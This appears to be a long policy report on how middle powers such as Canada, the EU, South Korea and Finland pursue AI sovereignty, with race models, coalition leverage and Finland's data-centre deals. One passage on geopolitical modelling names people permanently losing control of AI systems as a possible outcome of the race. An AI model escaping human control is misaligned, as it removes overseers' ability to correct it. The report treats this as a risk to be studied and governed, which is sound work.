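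The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026, eight days before the American order. The spending comes to more than C$2 billion, though Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) points out that ministers had already announced some of it. The strategy openly acknowledges that Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, that foreign companies own and control most of the country's AI data centres, and that factories abroad make nearly all the processors. The government expects Canadian companies to need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The sovereign data centres it is negotiating would supply 0.85 gigawatts by then, about 15 per cent of the total, and hyperscalers would supply much of the rest with the government's approval.

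Smaller companies would get C$700 million in subsidised computing, and a C$500 million fund would let the Canadian government buy shares in promising firms. The strategy's main purpose is to increase AI adoption. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI in 2024–25, and the government wants 60 per cent to do so by 2034.

Canada made its most conspicuous purchase later, on 29 October, when Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* values the company at nearly C$36 billion after the funding round, so the full amount would buy Canada about 4.5 per cent if it paid the same price as the other investors. The government pays in stages as Cohere reaches agreed milestones. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian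 AI firm Cohere* reports that, in return, the company must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030.

Those conditions give Ottawa real influence over Cohere, but not over everything the company needs. Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI processors, is also an investor. An earlier federal grant of up to C$240 million supports a data centre in Ontario where Cohere is the main tenant and its partner is CoreWeave, an American cloud company, according to the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. The strategy describes Cohere as one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world, which is generous given that American and Chinese models fill the top of the rankings. Cohere's selling point is the secure handling of sensitive data, and a ministry may well care more about that than about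 slightly higher benchmark scores.

The EU's gigafactories are very large data centres for training and running AI. As of November 2025, the EU planned to have five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. They would follow smaller "AI factories" and public supercomputers, including Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 processors, and Finland's own. Even on schedule, a gigafactory in 2027 would have half as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, although they would be newer. The EU would control where the gigafactories are, whose law applies and who gets to use them. But it would buy the processors from abroad, even though a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU would also still need developers to use the gigafactories. Europe's best-known one, France's Mistral, would have to compete with everybody else for computing time, unless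 the EU chose it as a champion over the objections of the other member states.

The United Arab Emirates has ample money and energy but relatively few engineers, and it has gone furthest in inviting American companies in. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. A state research institute also develops the country's own open models, the Falcon series. By the CNAS criteria of public intent and money, the Emirates is one of the world's leaders in sovereign AI. It does worse on the stricter test, because American firms run the flagship project on processors that need American export licences. In return, the Emirates gains a position that Washington would find hard to abandon and a return on its capital. It also invests abroad, including in Canadian data centres.

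South Korea's government wants the country to become the third AI superpower, and more than tripled its AI budget for 2026 to 9.9 trillion won, or $6.7 billion. The money goes to processors, to Korean foundation models (large general models that other companies can adapt), and to robots, factories and shipyards. Crawford and colleagues call South Korea perhaps the biggest winner among the middle powers so far. It holds part of the hardware layer, because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips that Nvidia's processors cannot work without. It still buys the processors themselves, and Nvidia promised in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000. After street protests in May 2026, officials helped to broker a settlement between Samsung's management and its unions over AI-related pay. The settlement is now causing resentment because some workers received bonuses of around 600 million won and others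 one per cent of that.

India spends far less per person than any of the others. Its national mission pays private data-centre operators to rent processors cheaply to universities and start-ups, some of which are training models for Indian languages. The government's most visible results are applications, such as a chatbot that tells farmers how to claim payments or how much fertiliser their soil needs. India controls the data and the public services, and could run open models on its 38,000 processors, though that is clearly too few for an attempt at the frontier.

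Private investment makes it harder to count AI capacity by country. In May 2026 Japan's SoftBank said it would invest up to €75 billion in data centres in France, more than three times the EU's commitment to the gigafactories. A Japanese company would own these French data centres, which would very likely run on American processors.

### Agreements to pool

Canada and Germany founded a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. Its members are to use common models, share infrastructure and research, and agree on how to evaluate AI systems. The strategy calls for a coalition that also combines its members' purchasing power. This may be the most practical part, because sovereign suppliers struggle in small national markets, and a company that can sell to several governments under one set of rules has a better chance of surviving.

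Next, on 14 April 2026, Finland's economic affairs minister, Sakari Puisto, met Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in Ottawa, and they committed to "exploring" Finland's participation in the alliance. The *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists possible joint work on access to compute, quantum research, the use of AI in government and industry, and frontier models with safety as a "foundational design principle". It mentions no funding, dates or specific projects. When Canada published its strategy seven weeks later, it named Germany as its anchor partner in the alliance and listed Finland separately, with Norway, for strengths in connectivity, space, digitalisation and critical minerals.

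In the item on frontier models, Finland expressed interest in helping to build such models five months before its president asked the world to control them. The two aims are compatible if the models are of the kind Canada has in mind. Canada's strategy promises support for safe-by-design research and singles out LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is developing AI to oversee other companies' AI agents.

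Companies have moved faster than governments. In April 2026, Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, once Germany's hope for a rival to OpenAI. Reuters' *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (2026) notes that Aleph Alpha had already given up developing large language models in favour of specialised business applications. The deal therefore pooled customers and staff but did not change the number of middle-power laboratories training large models. Germany plans to take a stake in the combined company for a symbolic €1, according to NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. The stake carries special governance rights to protect "digital sovereignty", and the company promises to keep jobs and research in Germany. Canada and Germany will then both hold promises from Cohere about where it will invest. These promises do not conflict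 yet, but they could if Cohere had to close an office.

New Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit the same February, the first meeting in the Bletchley series held in a developing country. India put access, skills and development ahead of frontier risk, much as France had a year earlier. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, joined China and dozens of others in endorsing a voluntary declaration, which suggests that the declaration asked little of either country. Smaller groups were more useful to middle powers. France has been pushing for a joint research centre with India in New Delhi, and has sought scientific agreements and business contacts with South Korea and Japan.

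The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* objects that Canada offers itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative even though it has no functioning AI law or meaningful protections for workers.

### The case for a shared frontier laboratory

All of these agreements leave the most capable models under American and Chinese control. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have argued that middle powers should jointly build one of their own. In a brief presented by Public AI (2025), the computer scientist Joshua Tan, the economist Diane Coyle and two colleagues call the idea an "Airbus for AI", after the planemaker that European governments created jointly because none of their national manufacturers could match Boeing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument.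 Its 29 authors include Bengio. Another of them, Miailhe, called for slowing the AI race ten months later.

Abecassis and colleagues start from the same choice between depending on foreign suppliers and missing out on AI's benefits. They add that a supplier could copy its customers' sensitive data, and that a country without frontier AI would also fall behind militarily. They arrive at a joint project by ruling out the alternatives. Closed foreign models are cheap at first, but the supplier can withdraw them. Open models reduce the dependence but lag behind the best closed ones, by three months on some measures and more than six overall. National champions are expensive, duplicate one another's work and may end up with foreign owners anyway.

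Countries can save money by training a model together, because training costs the same whether five million or five hundred million people use the result. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country pays for its own use with or without partners. If the leading training run of 2028 costs $6.6 billion, as the *Blueprint* projects, ten equal partners would pay $660 million each for a model that all of them could use. If each country trained a similar model of its own, the ten would spend $66 billion in total. Partners could also share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, which is among the most expensive parts of the work.

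The authors also argue that countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to sell AI to banks, hospitals and defence ministries, which want reliable systems that they control.

Seven months after the paper's publication, the American order was a fairly exact example of the risk it had described. The order also strengthened the paper's case against relying on open models. The paper argues that governments may forbid the release of open models once these become dangerous enough, and that the free alternative would then stop improving. In June 2026 the US government showed that it would act against a released model within days.

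### Cost, speed and control

The *Blueprint* estimates that the leading computing cluster of 2028 will cost about $21 billion. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious attempt would cost around $500 billion over four years. Leicht, a sceptic who set out to describe what success would take, warns that his figures may be off by a lot, though probably not by an order of magnitude. More than half the money, $275–300 billion, would go on about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. The five EU gigafactories together would have about a sixth as many chips. Buying the useful half of the existing middle-power AI companies would cost another $25 billion.

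The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A cluster is enough to train a model once, but to stay at the frontier, a laboratory also has to run thousands of experiments, refine each model after its initial training, and keep its own coding agents working on the next one. Abecassis and colleagues accept that continuous research costs far more than a single model, but hope that clever methods will make up for smaller budgets, as they did to some extent for China's DeepSeek and for Mistral. Leicht replies that a laboratory with more compute would probably find such methods first.

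He seems right about staying at the frontier. A cheaper project might produce a good model some months behind, but it would compete with Chinese open models that are free to download. The project's members would have to value the model because it is theirs and comes from developers they trust, and some would, particularly for defence.

Even $500 billion is a conceivable sum for a large group of rich countries. Leicht compares it to the special debt packages Germany has taken on alone, and points out that the governments would own a valuable company if the project succeeded. But no government has proposed anything close to that sum. Spread over four years, it comes to $125 billion a year, nearly nineteen times South Korea's AI budget for 2026.

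Money can only partly make up for a lack of time. Meta and xAI had far more of both than any middle power has had, and still struggled to keep up with the leaders. Leicht's best counterexample is Germany's response to the 2022 gas crisis, when it built liquefied gas terminals within ten months despite its reputation for slow construction. He would start in places with spare power, such as the nuclear-heavy grids of France and Finland. But terminals are a known technology, and a frontier laboratory also needs a few hundred exceptional researchers. The *Blueprint* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who were born in Europe or India but have spent their careers in California. They might return for enough money and an interesting project, but their birthplace is weak evidence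 that they would.

The governments would also have to agree on who is in charge. Leicht would give the technical work to a company with strong leaders and keep government officials out of it. Each member would appoint a senior "czar" to carry messages between its government and the laboratory. The laboratory would have offices in several cities, partly so that no single country could shut it down.

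This might work as long as every member stays. The United States would have good reason to lure members away one at a time with data centres or exemptions from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would refuse. He expects a founding group of the EU, Canada and Australia, which leaves out Britain, with the best safety institute, and South Korea, with most of the memory chips. He would require members to hand over money and infrastructure at the start, on terms that prevent them from taking it back. Finance ministers will want to be able to withdraw their contributions because the project may fail.

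The hardest objection is that the three million processors would come from Nvidia, and the United States could block the sale with the same kind of legal instrument it used against Fable 5. Abecassis and colleagues deliberately postpone this problem. They advise members to concentrate on models first, and expect capable models to help remove the other dependences later. That is defensible if the United States tolerates the project in its early years, when the project would need the chips most.

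Other analysts would rather see middle powers compete in using AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence institute RUSI, favours narrow applications in farming, shipbuilding and health care, which Britain and Canada could develop together. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that only the two leading states could plausibly control every layer of AI, and that others can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also advises against cutting valuable foreign partnerships to become self-sufficient. Leicht himself prefers deals that secure access and make American companies depend on US allies in turn, and regards the shared laboratory as a fallback if those deals fail.

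Estonia, with 1.3 million people, has gone about as far as any country in deploying AI. It has put chatbots in all its schools through a partnership with OpenAI, and is giving Meta four billion pieces of Estonian-language data because it fears that the language will die out in digital use if models handle it badly. Its prime minister built a dashboard of government priorities on Anthropic's Claude. A tool like that could have kept working in June on one of the older models that Anthropic left running. An older model would be a poorer substitute for a bank or power company defending itself against attackers who have the newest one, which is why the governments that asked for Mythos in April did so on behalf of their financial systems.

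## What states without frontier developers can achieve: the arguments of 2025 and 2026

A state that cannot build a frontier model can still try to influence how foreign companies build theirs. Its chances of success depend partly on why those companies take risks that many of their own leaders find alarming. Most researchers who have modelled the problem blame competition. That is harder for an outsider to change than ignorance, which better science would help reduce.

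### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team also feels some enmity, e, towards the others, ranging from zero, where it doesn't mind who wins, to one, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

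Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that exceeds one. With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take every precaution.

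Diplomats can reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Their most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This is a problem for governments that want to publish what each company's models can do. However, the model lets teams choose any level of safety, and an enforced minimum would limit the risks they could take.

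In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the teams with firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They assume that it is enormously valuable to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe for everyone. As more firms enter, each moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

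The Chicago model also gives outsiders a reason to be cautious about restricting chips. In the model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety that the risk falls. Extra resources raise the risk only when many firms are racing. A government that withheld chips from a handful of developers could therefore make them less careful. It is unclear whether today's five or so leading American developers count as few or many.

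*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares an AI race with development under a common rule. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a rule binds all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent.

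Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are judgments, not predictions, so the comparison between policies is more useful. If every lab had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, up from 5 per cent, but could develop AI as fast as it liked, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6 per cent. If one lab slowed down alone, its rivals would only partly follow. For middle powers, a rule on testing is therefore worth much less if it does not also limit the pace of development, and a promise from the most cautious company cannot replace a rule that binds its competitors.

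Even clear evidence of danger might not slow the race. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms both rivals whoever causes it, so the danger cancels out when each rival compares racing with waiting. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The danger cancels out only if it is the same whoever goes first. If a government believes that its own restraint would make catastrophe less likely, the danger is a reason to stop, and a warning from scientists or a safety institute could change its decision.

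*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence. Its participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They had no voters or shareholders to answer to, so the result may not carry over to governments and companies. But it suggests a risk in building a joint frontier laboratory for middle powers, which would add a competitor that starts from behind. In the Chicago model, a public project can make the race safer if it puts safety before speed. The laboratory's members would have to keep to that priority while behind.

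### Middle powers in a race between others

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also covers countries that have no developer of their own. It predicts that the United States and China will run heavily state-backed projects to build superintelligence, which could end in three ways: one side gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, people permanently lose control of the systems, or the side falling behind attacks and starts a major war. Middle powers can neither compete nor stop the race alone, so they may ally with one side and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron finishes first, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war, and even then the ally has no protection against the patron.

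Chatham House describes a milder form of alignment, in which a country commits itself to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. That bargain is reasonable if AI remains an important but ordinary industry. The bleaker forecast assumes that AI will soon automate AI research, so that the leader's advantage can only grow. If progress levels off before then, the future is much harder to predict, according to the same paper.

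The same researchers have drafted an agreement that middle powers could sign before either superpower agreed to anything. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member went further into dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that such research is as threatening as an armed attack. Members would all act at the same time so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

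The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The population condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, and the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have fewer than 800 million. The coalition would need India or a long list of other developing countries, many of which asked for more AI in Geneva in July 2026. The drafters also acknowledge that they are short of time, since a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept total isolation for a chance of victory.

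Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the draft for its honesty about what it would take to stop a superpower, but calls it an "outright impossible sell" because it offers members no safe way to back out and any member that defected would be richly rewarded. Writing in January 2026, he complains more broadly that safety advocates keep trying to use middle powers to pressure American companies. In his view, rules with effects abroad work best when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly, before politicians notice. Europe's data protection law passed that way, but AI is now too prominent, and a developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the American government for help.

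He adds that such campaigns use a government's limited influence in Washington for the benefit of the whole world, which voters may not appreciate. They also let American opponents of regulation dismiss safety as a foreign idea. He wants middle powers to prepare for the harms they will face at home. Criminals may use AI against rich countries with weak defences. If American AI companies displace foreign workers, Washington can tax the profits, but the workers' own governments mostly cannot.

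Leicht was probably right about enforcement, but he underestimated how interested national leaders would become. He wrote before the restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published in June, described a rare opening for middle powers to coordinate, with the threat visible and companies willing to cooperate.

In a June interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht was no more hopeful about a slowdown. He argued that a pause applied equally to everyone would hurt the United States most, because its whole strategy is a bet on AGI, while China would gain time to catch up in chip manufacturing. He thought a ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve themselves had better prospects than a general ban on superintelligence.

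Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* is closer to Leicht than to the agreement's drafters, but its final aim is more ambitious. Middle powers would first secure access to frontier AI and build the factories, robots and batteries that powerful AI makes more valuable, and those with nuclear weapons would keep them. They would then use the influence this preserved to make sure that an eventual superintelligence would refuse to crush them. Forethought doesn't recommend that they try to build their own frontier models.

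### Six levers and what they cost

Judith Dada, writing in the Economist after the Fable shutdown, listed what each country could bring to a coalition. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* summarises her list as chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, semiconductor equipment from Japan, energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and talent and security expertise from Britain. Dada had in mind a bargain for access to American models. A coalition seeking to restrain those models would have the same assets but be asking for much more.

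Governments have used access to customers more than any other source of leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes it in its definition of an AI middle power. The EU, with about 450 million people, has the most of this leverage. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all signed its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to CFG. It is less certain that they would keep to the code if it delayed an important release. Shutting out a model also hurts the government that does it, because its own firms and hospitals lose the tool, so the threat is more believable if they have a decent substitute.

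Chipmaking equipment gives the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea the most physical power over AI. Making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and losing one input can halt production far downstream. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge notes that a government could use ASML's machines as a "weapon" to cut any country off from advanced chips.

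Withholding the machines would take effect slowly, because existing data centres would keep working and only later ones would suffer. The Netherlands would lose sales and give its customers a reason to develop replacements, which the United States and China would probably manage within several years. American export rules also limit Dutch control over the machines. In January Leicht called the use of such leverage "economically suicidal". By June he thought that middle powers might have to threaten it, though only to get Nvidia's chips for a laboratory of their own. The two positions are compatible, because Washington could end a dispute over the laboratory by letting Nvidia sell the chips, whereas agreeing to slow down would mean giving up its lead.

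Energy and building sites are easier to bargain with. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the power data centres need. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030. Leicht suggests that countries build data centres quickly and rent them to American companies, on condition that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale to them. He would sign with the companies rather than with Washington, so that they would lobby against the next export order to protect their investment. The country would mostly give up electricity and land, plus whatever another tenant would have offered. But a coalition that sells power for frontier AI speeds up its development. Developers can also build elsewhere, since most new compute still goes to the United States.

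Talent is a weak lever because a democracy can't forbid its engineers to emigrate. Telecom Live's *Digital swing states* reports that nearly 70 per cent of top-tier AI researchers are in the United States and China. That leaves about 30 per cent for all other countries, far less than Abecassis and colleagues found when they also counted emigrants. Even a small testing team is expensive for a ministry if it has to pay a frontier lab's salaries.

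Testing expertise costs far less than a chip embargo and provokes less opposition. Miailhe notes in The Korea Times that Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore cooperate in the network of safety institutes, which Britain now manages. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, and the institutes could supply one. But governments did not design the network for political action, and its institutes can test only what companies give them access to, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1.

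Some countries might go further and check whether powers that distrust each other are keeping their agreements. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as possible brokers that gain room for manoeuvre by delaying commitments, siding with different powers on different issues, and translating between their rules. CFG wants Europe to offer the tools for such a role, including ways to track hardware and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A broker has to stay acceptable to both sides, so a country that has just threatened to cut off chip supplies would be a poor candidate.

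The last lever is the number of governments that ask for the same thing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders backed the September call, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. Signing requires little of a government, which explains both the length of the list and its limited effect. Miailhe cites the protection of the ozone layer as a precedent. States agreed in 1985 on definitions and a forum for comparing data, and had a binding treaty two years later. The number of states involved helped to spread the rule, but the United States, a major producer of the chemicals and the country with the most to restrict, already wanted it and was among the treaty's strongest supporters.

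### An illustration: a testing rule and a share of revenue

This example uses invented figures to show how market access works. A developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide. A coalition of states says it will shut the developer out unless independent evaluators test each new model before anyone anywhere can use it. Testing costs the developer $0.5 billion a year. Waiting for the results costs another $2.5 billion, mostly because customers go to rivals that did not wait. The developer therefore accepts the rule if refusing would lose it more than $3 billion a year in revenue.

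If the coalition accounts for 25 per cent of the developer's revenue, refusing would cost the developer $10 billion, so it accepts. At 5 per cent, refusing would cost $2 billion, so it leaves the market. Accepting and refusing cost the same at 7.5 per cent.

The coalition could limit its demand to testing before release in its own countries. Even if the developer then earned nothing there for one month a year, the loss would be small.

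| Coalition's share of revenue | Revenue at stake | Cost if release waits everywhere | Cost if release waits only in the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | $10 billion | $3 billion: accepts | $1.33 billion: accepts |
| 5 per cent | $2 billion | $3 billion: refuses | $0.67 billion: accepts |

A small market can probably get developers to test a model before selling it to customers there, but it would need to provide a large share of their revenue to delay a release elsewhere. A rule limited to its own market gives the coalition little protection against a model that criminals can already use from another country, and it does not slow the race to develop AI.

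The calculation also overstates the coalition's leverage, because it counts revenue rather than profit. If half of each dollar goes on serving the customer, only $5 billion is at stake at a 25 per cent share, and the coalition needs 15 per cent to break even. Delay could also cost more in a close race, where a few weeks might decide who leads. A developer could then value the delay at $10 billion and refuse the rule even at 25 per cent. The race models suggest that testing would matter most in a close race.

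### Free riders, retaliation and divided interests

A country can stay out of the coalition and still enjoy the safer models that result. This does little harm to a testing rule, since a test that satisfies the EU costs no more if Brazil also benefits. It does more harm to an embargo. If the Netherlands stops selling chipmaking machines, it bears the losses while every other country shares the benefit, and an outsider that takes over the business gains even more. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has proposed a halt to superintelligence, replies that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud access. That would be persuasive if the United States were a member. Middle powers control the chipmaking machines and much of the memory, but American companies design the leading processors and own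 most of the computing capacity.

Retaliation would probably reach beyond AI. According to Brookings, Washington could attach conditions to advanced processors, tighten cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use security ties to discourage members, even if they frame their effort carefully. Brookings advises middle powers against using their supply-chain positions to apply pressure. Leicht adds that members could lose American coding agents, which a new laboratory would depend on, and intelligence cooperation, including over Ukraine. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, would presumably give up a good deal of its AI policy to keep that cooperation.

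The prospect of retaliation can be enough to defeat the coalition if it leads a developer to expect that the members will give in. In the illustration, the coalition with 25 per cent of revenue puts $10 billion at stake, but the developer loses that money only if the members carry out their threat. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will give in, it expects to lose $2 billion by refusing. That is less than the $3 billion cost of complying, so it refuses and waits for them to give in. It complies only if it thinks they are at least 30 per cent likely to hold firm.

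The United States can punish some middle powers and spare others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to the exemptions for trusted partners that officials discussed in June 2026, and argues that Washington can restore access to models selectively to reward countries that align with it. Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement for secure AI supply chains, gives it another way to divide the group. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories, although France at first opposed the EU's joining. In August Reuters reported on a draft American letter warning that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

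Even if a coalition held together, its members would want different things from it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes an EU-led group that builds AI jointly, and its members would want more chips, not fewer. The Emirates want tenants for their data centres, and South Korea wants to sell memory to Nvidia. A country with no AI industry would be easy to recruit, but it would add little to the revenue or machines that the coalition could withhold. Compensation could help, such as a fund that paid Dutch and Korean firms for lost sales, but countries such as Finland would then have to pay into it while competing with one another for American data centres.

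## Finland's AI policy at home, 2017 to 2026

Finland is competing successfully with other countries for American data centres. It offers cheap electricity and a cool climate, and record unemployment makes the investment welcome. Much of what it hopes to earn from AI would come from hosting the companies whose models its president wants under international control.

### National strategies

Finland's first national AI programme, the Age of Artificial Intelligence, ran from 2017 to 2019, and its second, Artificial Intelligence 4.0, from 2020 to 2022, according to VTT, RISE and TNO's *Comparison of AI policies and programmes in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden* (2023). The Digital Compass, a plan for digital policy up to 2030, followed in late 2022. It had no budget of its own, and OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* notes that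 it did not treat AI as a separate topic. An update sent to parliament, Finnish Government's *Uusi suunta Suomen digitaaliseen kompassiin* (2026), treats AI separately and extends some of the goals to 2035. It defines sovereignty as the ability to decide critical matters on one's own terms, keep control of data and carry on during disruptions. This is close to the stricter test of sovereign AI because it concerns continuity more than spending. Among other remedies, the update proposes that public bodies buy critical systems in a way that leaves them an alternative.

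### Public computing and public money

The state's main AI asset is LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani that Finland hosts for the EU's joint supercomputing programme. Finland's share of the budget was about €48 million, and in March 2024 it pledged up to €250 million more towards a new machine. Researchers used LUMI in 2023 to train what was then the largest Finnish language model. An "AI factory" linked to LUMI, one of 19 in the EU, offers companies and researchers computing power, data and expert help. The government confirmed in June 2025 that it also wants one of the EU's planned gigafactories, according to Dawn.fi's *Suomi nousemassa Euroopan tekoälykeskukseksi* (2026).

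Computer Weekly's *Finland drives AI growth amid low take-up concerns* (2026) reports that the 2026 budget sets aside €1 billion for AI-related projects from 2026 to 2028. That is about €180 per inhabitant, several times the per-inhabitant figure for Canada's strategy, though "AI-related" can include many kinds of spending. Separately, Tesi, a state-owned investment company, has backed a partnership between Nokia and the Finnish company NestAI with €100 million to develop AI for defence.

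Finnish companies have so far got little out of AI. In a survey by the bank OP Pohjola and the consultancy Accenture, only 11 per cent of companies used AI strategically. About 70 per cent of executives surveyed said it had not raised turnover as expected, and 68 per cent said it had not helped cut costs. Accenture sells advice on this problem, but the executives had no obvious reason to understate the returns on their own investments.

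### Google's €13 billion

On 9 September 2026 Google announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland over 2027 and 2028. Its annual investment would be nearly twenty times the state's annual AI spending. It will build data centres in Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala and expand the one in Hamina, on the site of a paper mill it bought in 2009. Gândul's *Google investește 13 miliarde de euro în AI din Finlanda* reports Google's estimates that construction would add €3.6 billion a year to Finland's economic output and support 37,000 jobs, and that the finished sites would support about 7,000.

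The deal also covers electricity. Google signed a 22-year agreement with the energy company Fortum over the Loviisa nuclear plant. It will buy up to half of the plant's output from 2030 to 2049, according to Realitatea de Vaslui's *Google investește 13 miliarde de euro în Europa*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*, also lists 629 megawatts of new wind power and a 94-megawatt battery.

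Other companies are coming to Finland too. Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, plans a 310-megawatt site in Lappeenranta. Microsoft has signed a preliminary agreement for 190 hectares of land on the west coast, and TikTok is investing €1 billion in a data centre in Kouvola, according to ITPro's *Google announces €13 billion infrastructure build-out in burgeoning European data center hub*.

President Trump objected on 14 September to Google's plan to build data centres in Finland. He wrote on his social network that the company was going there because it found permits hard to get in the United States. "I am not happy about this, and want them to change their thinking," he added. ERR's *Trump kritiseeris Google'i kava rajada Soome andmekeskused* cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area. Trump's complaint seems at odds with his own programme for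 exporting American AI, which includes data centres.

Stubb responded the next day that Finland was happy about the investment and that it would do "a lot of good" for relations between the two countries, according to Hindustan Times' *Finnish president Stubb speaks to AFP about Trump, Russia and saunas*. He was due to meet Trump the following week at the United Nations, where he would also launch the call for control of frontier AI.

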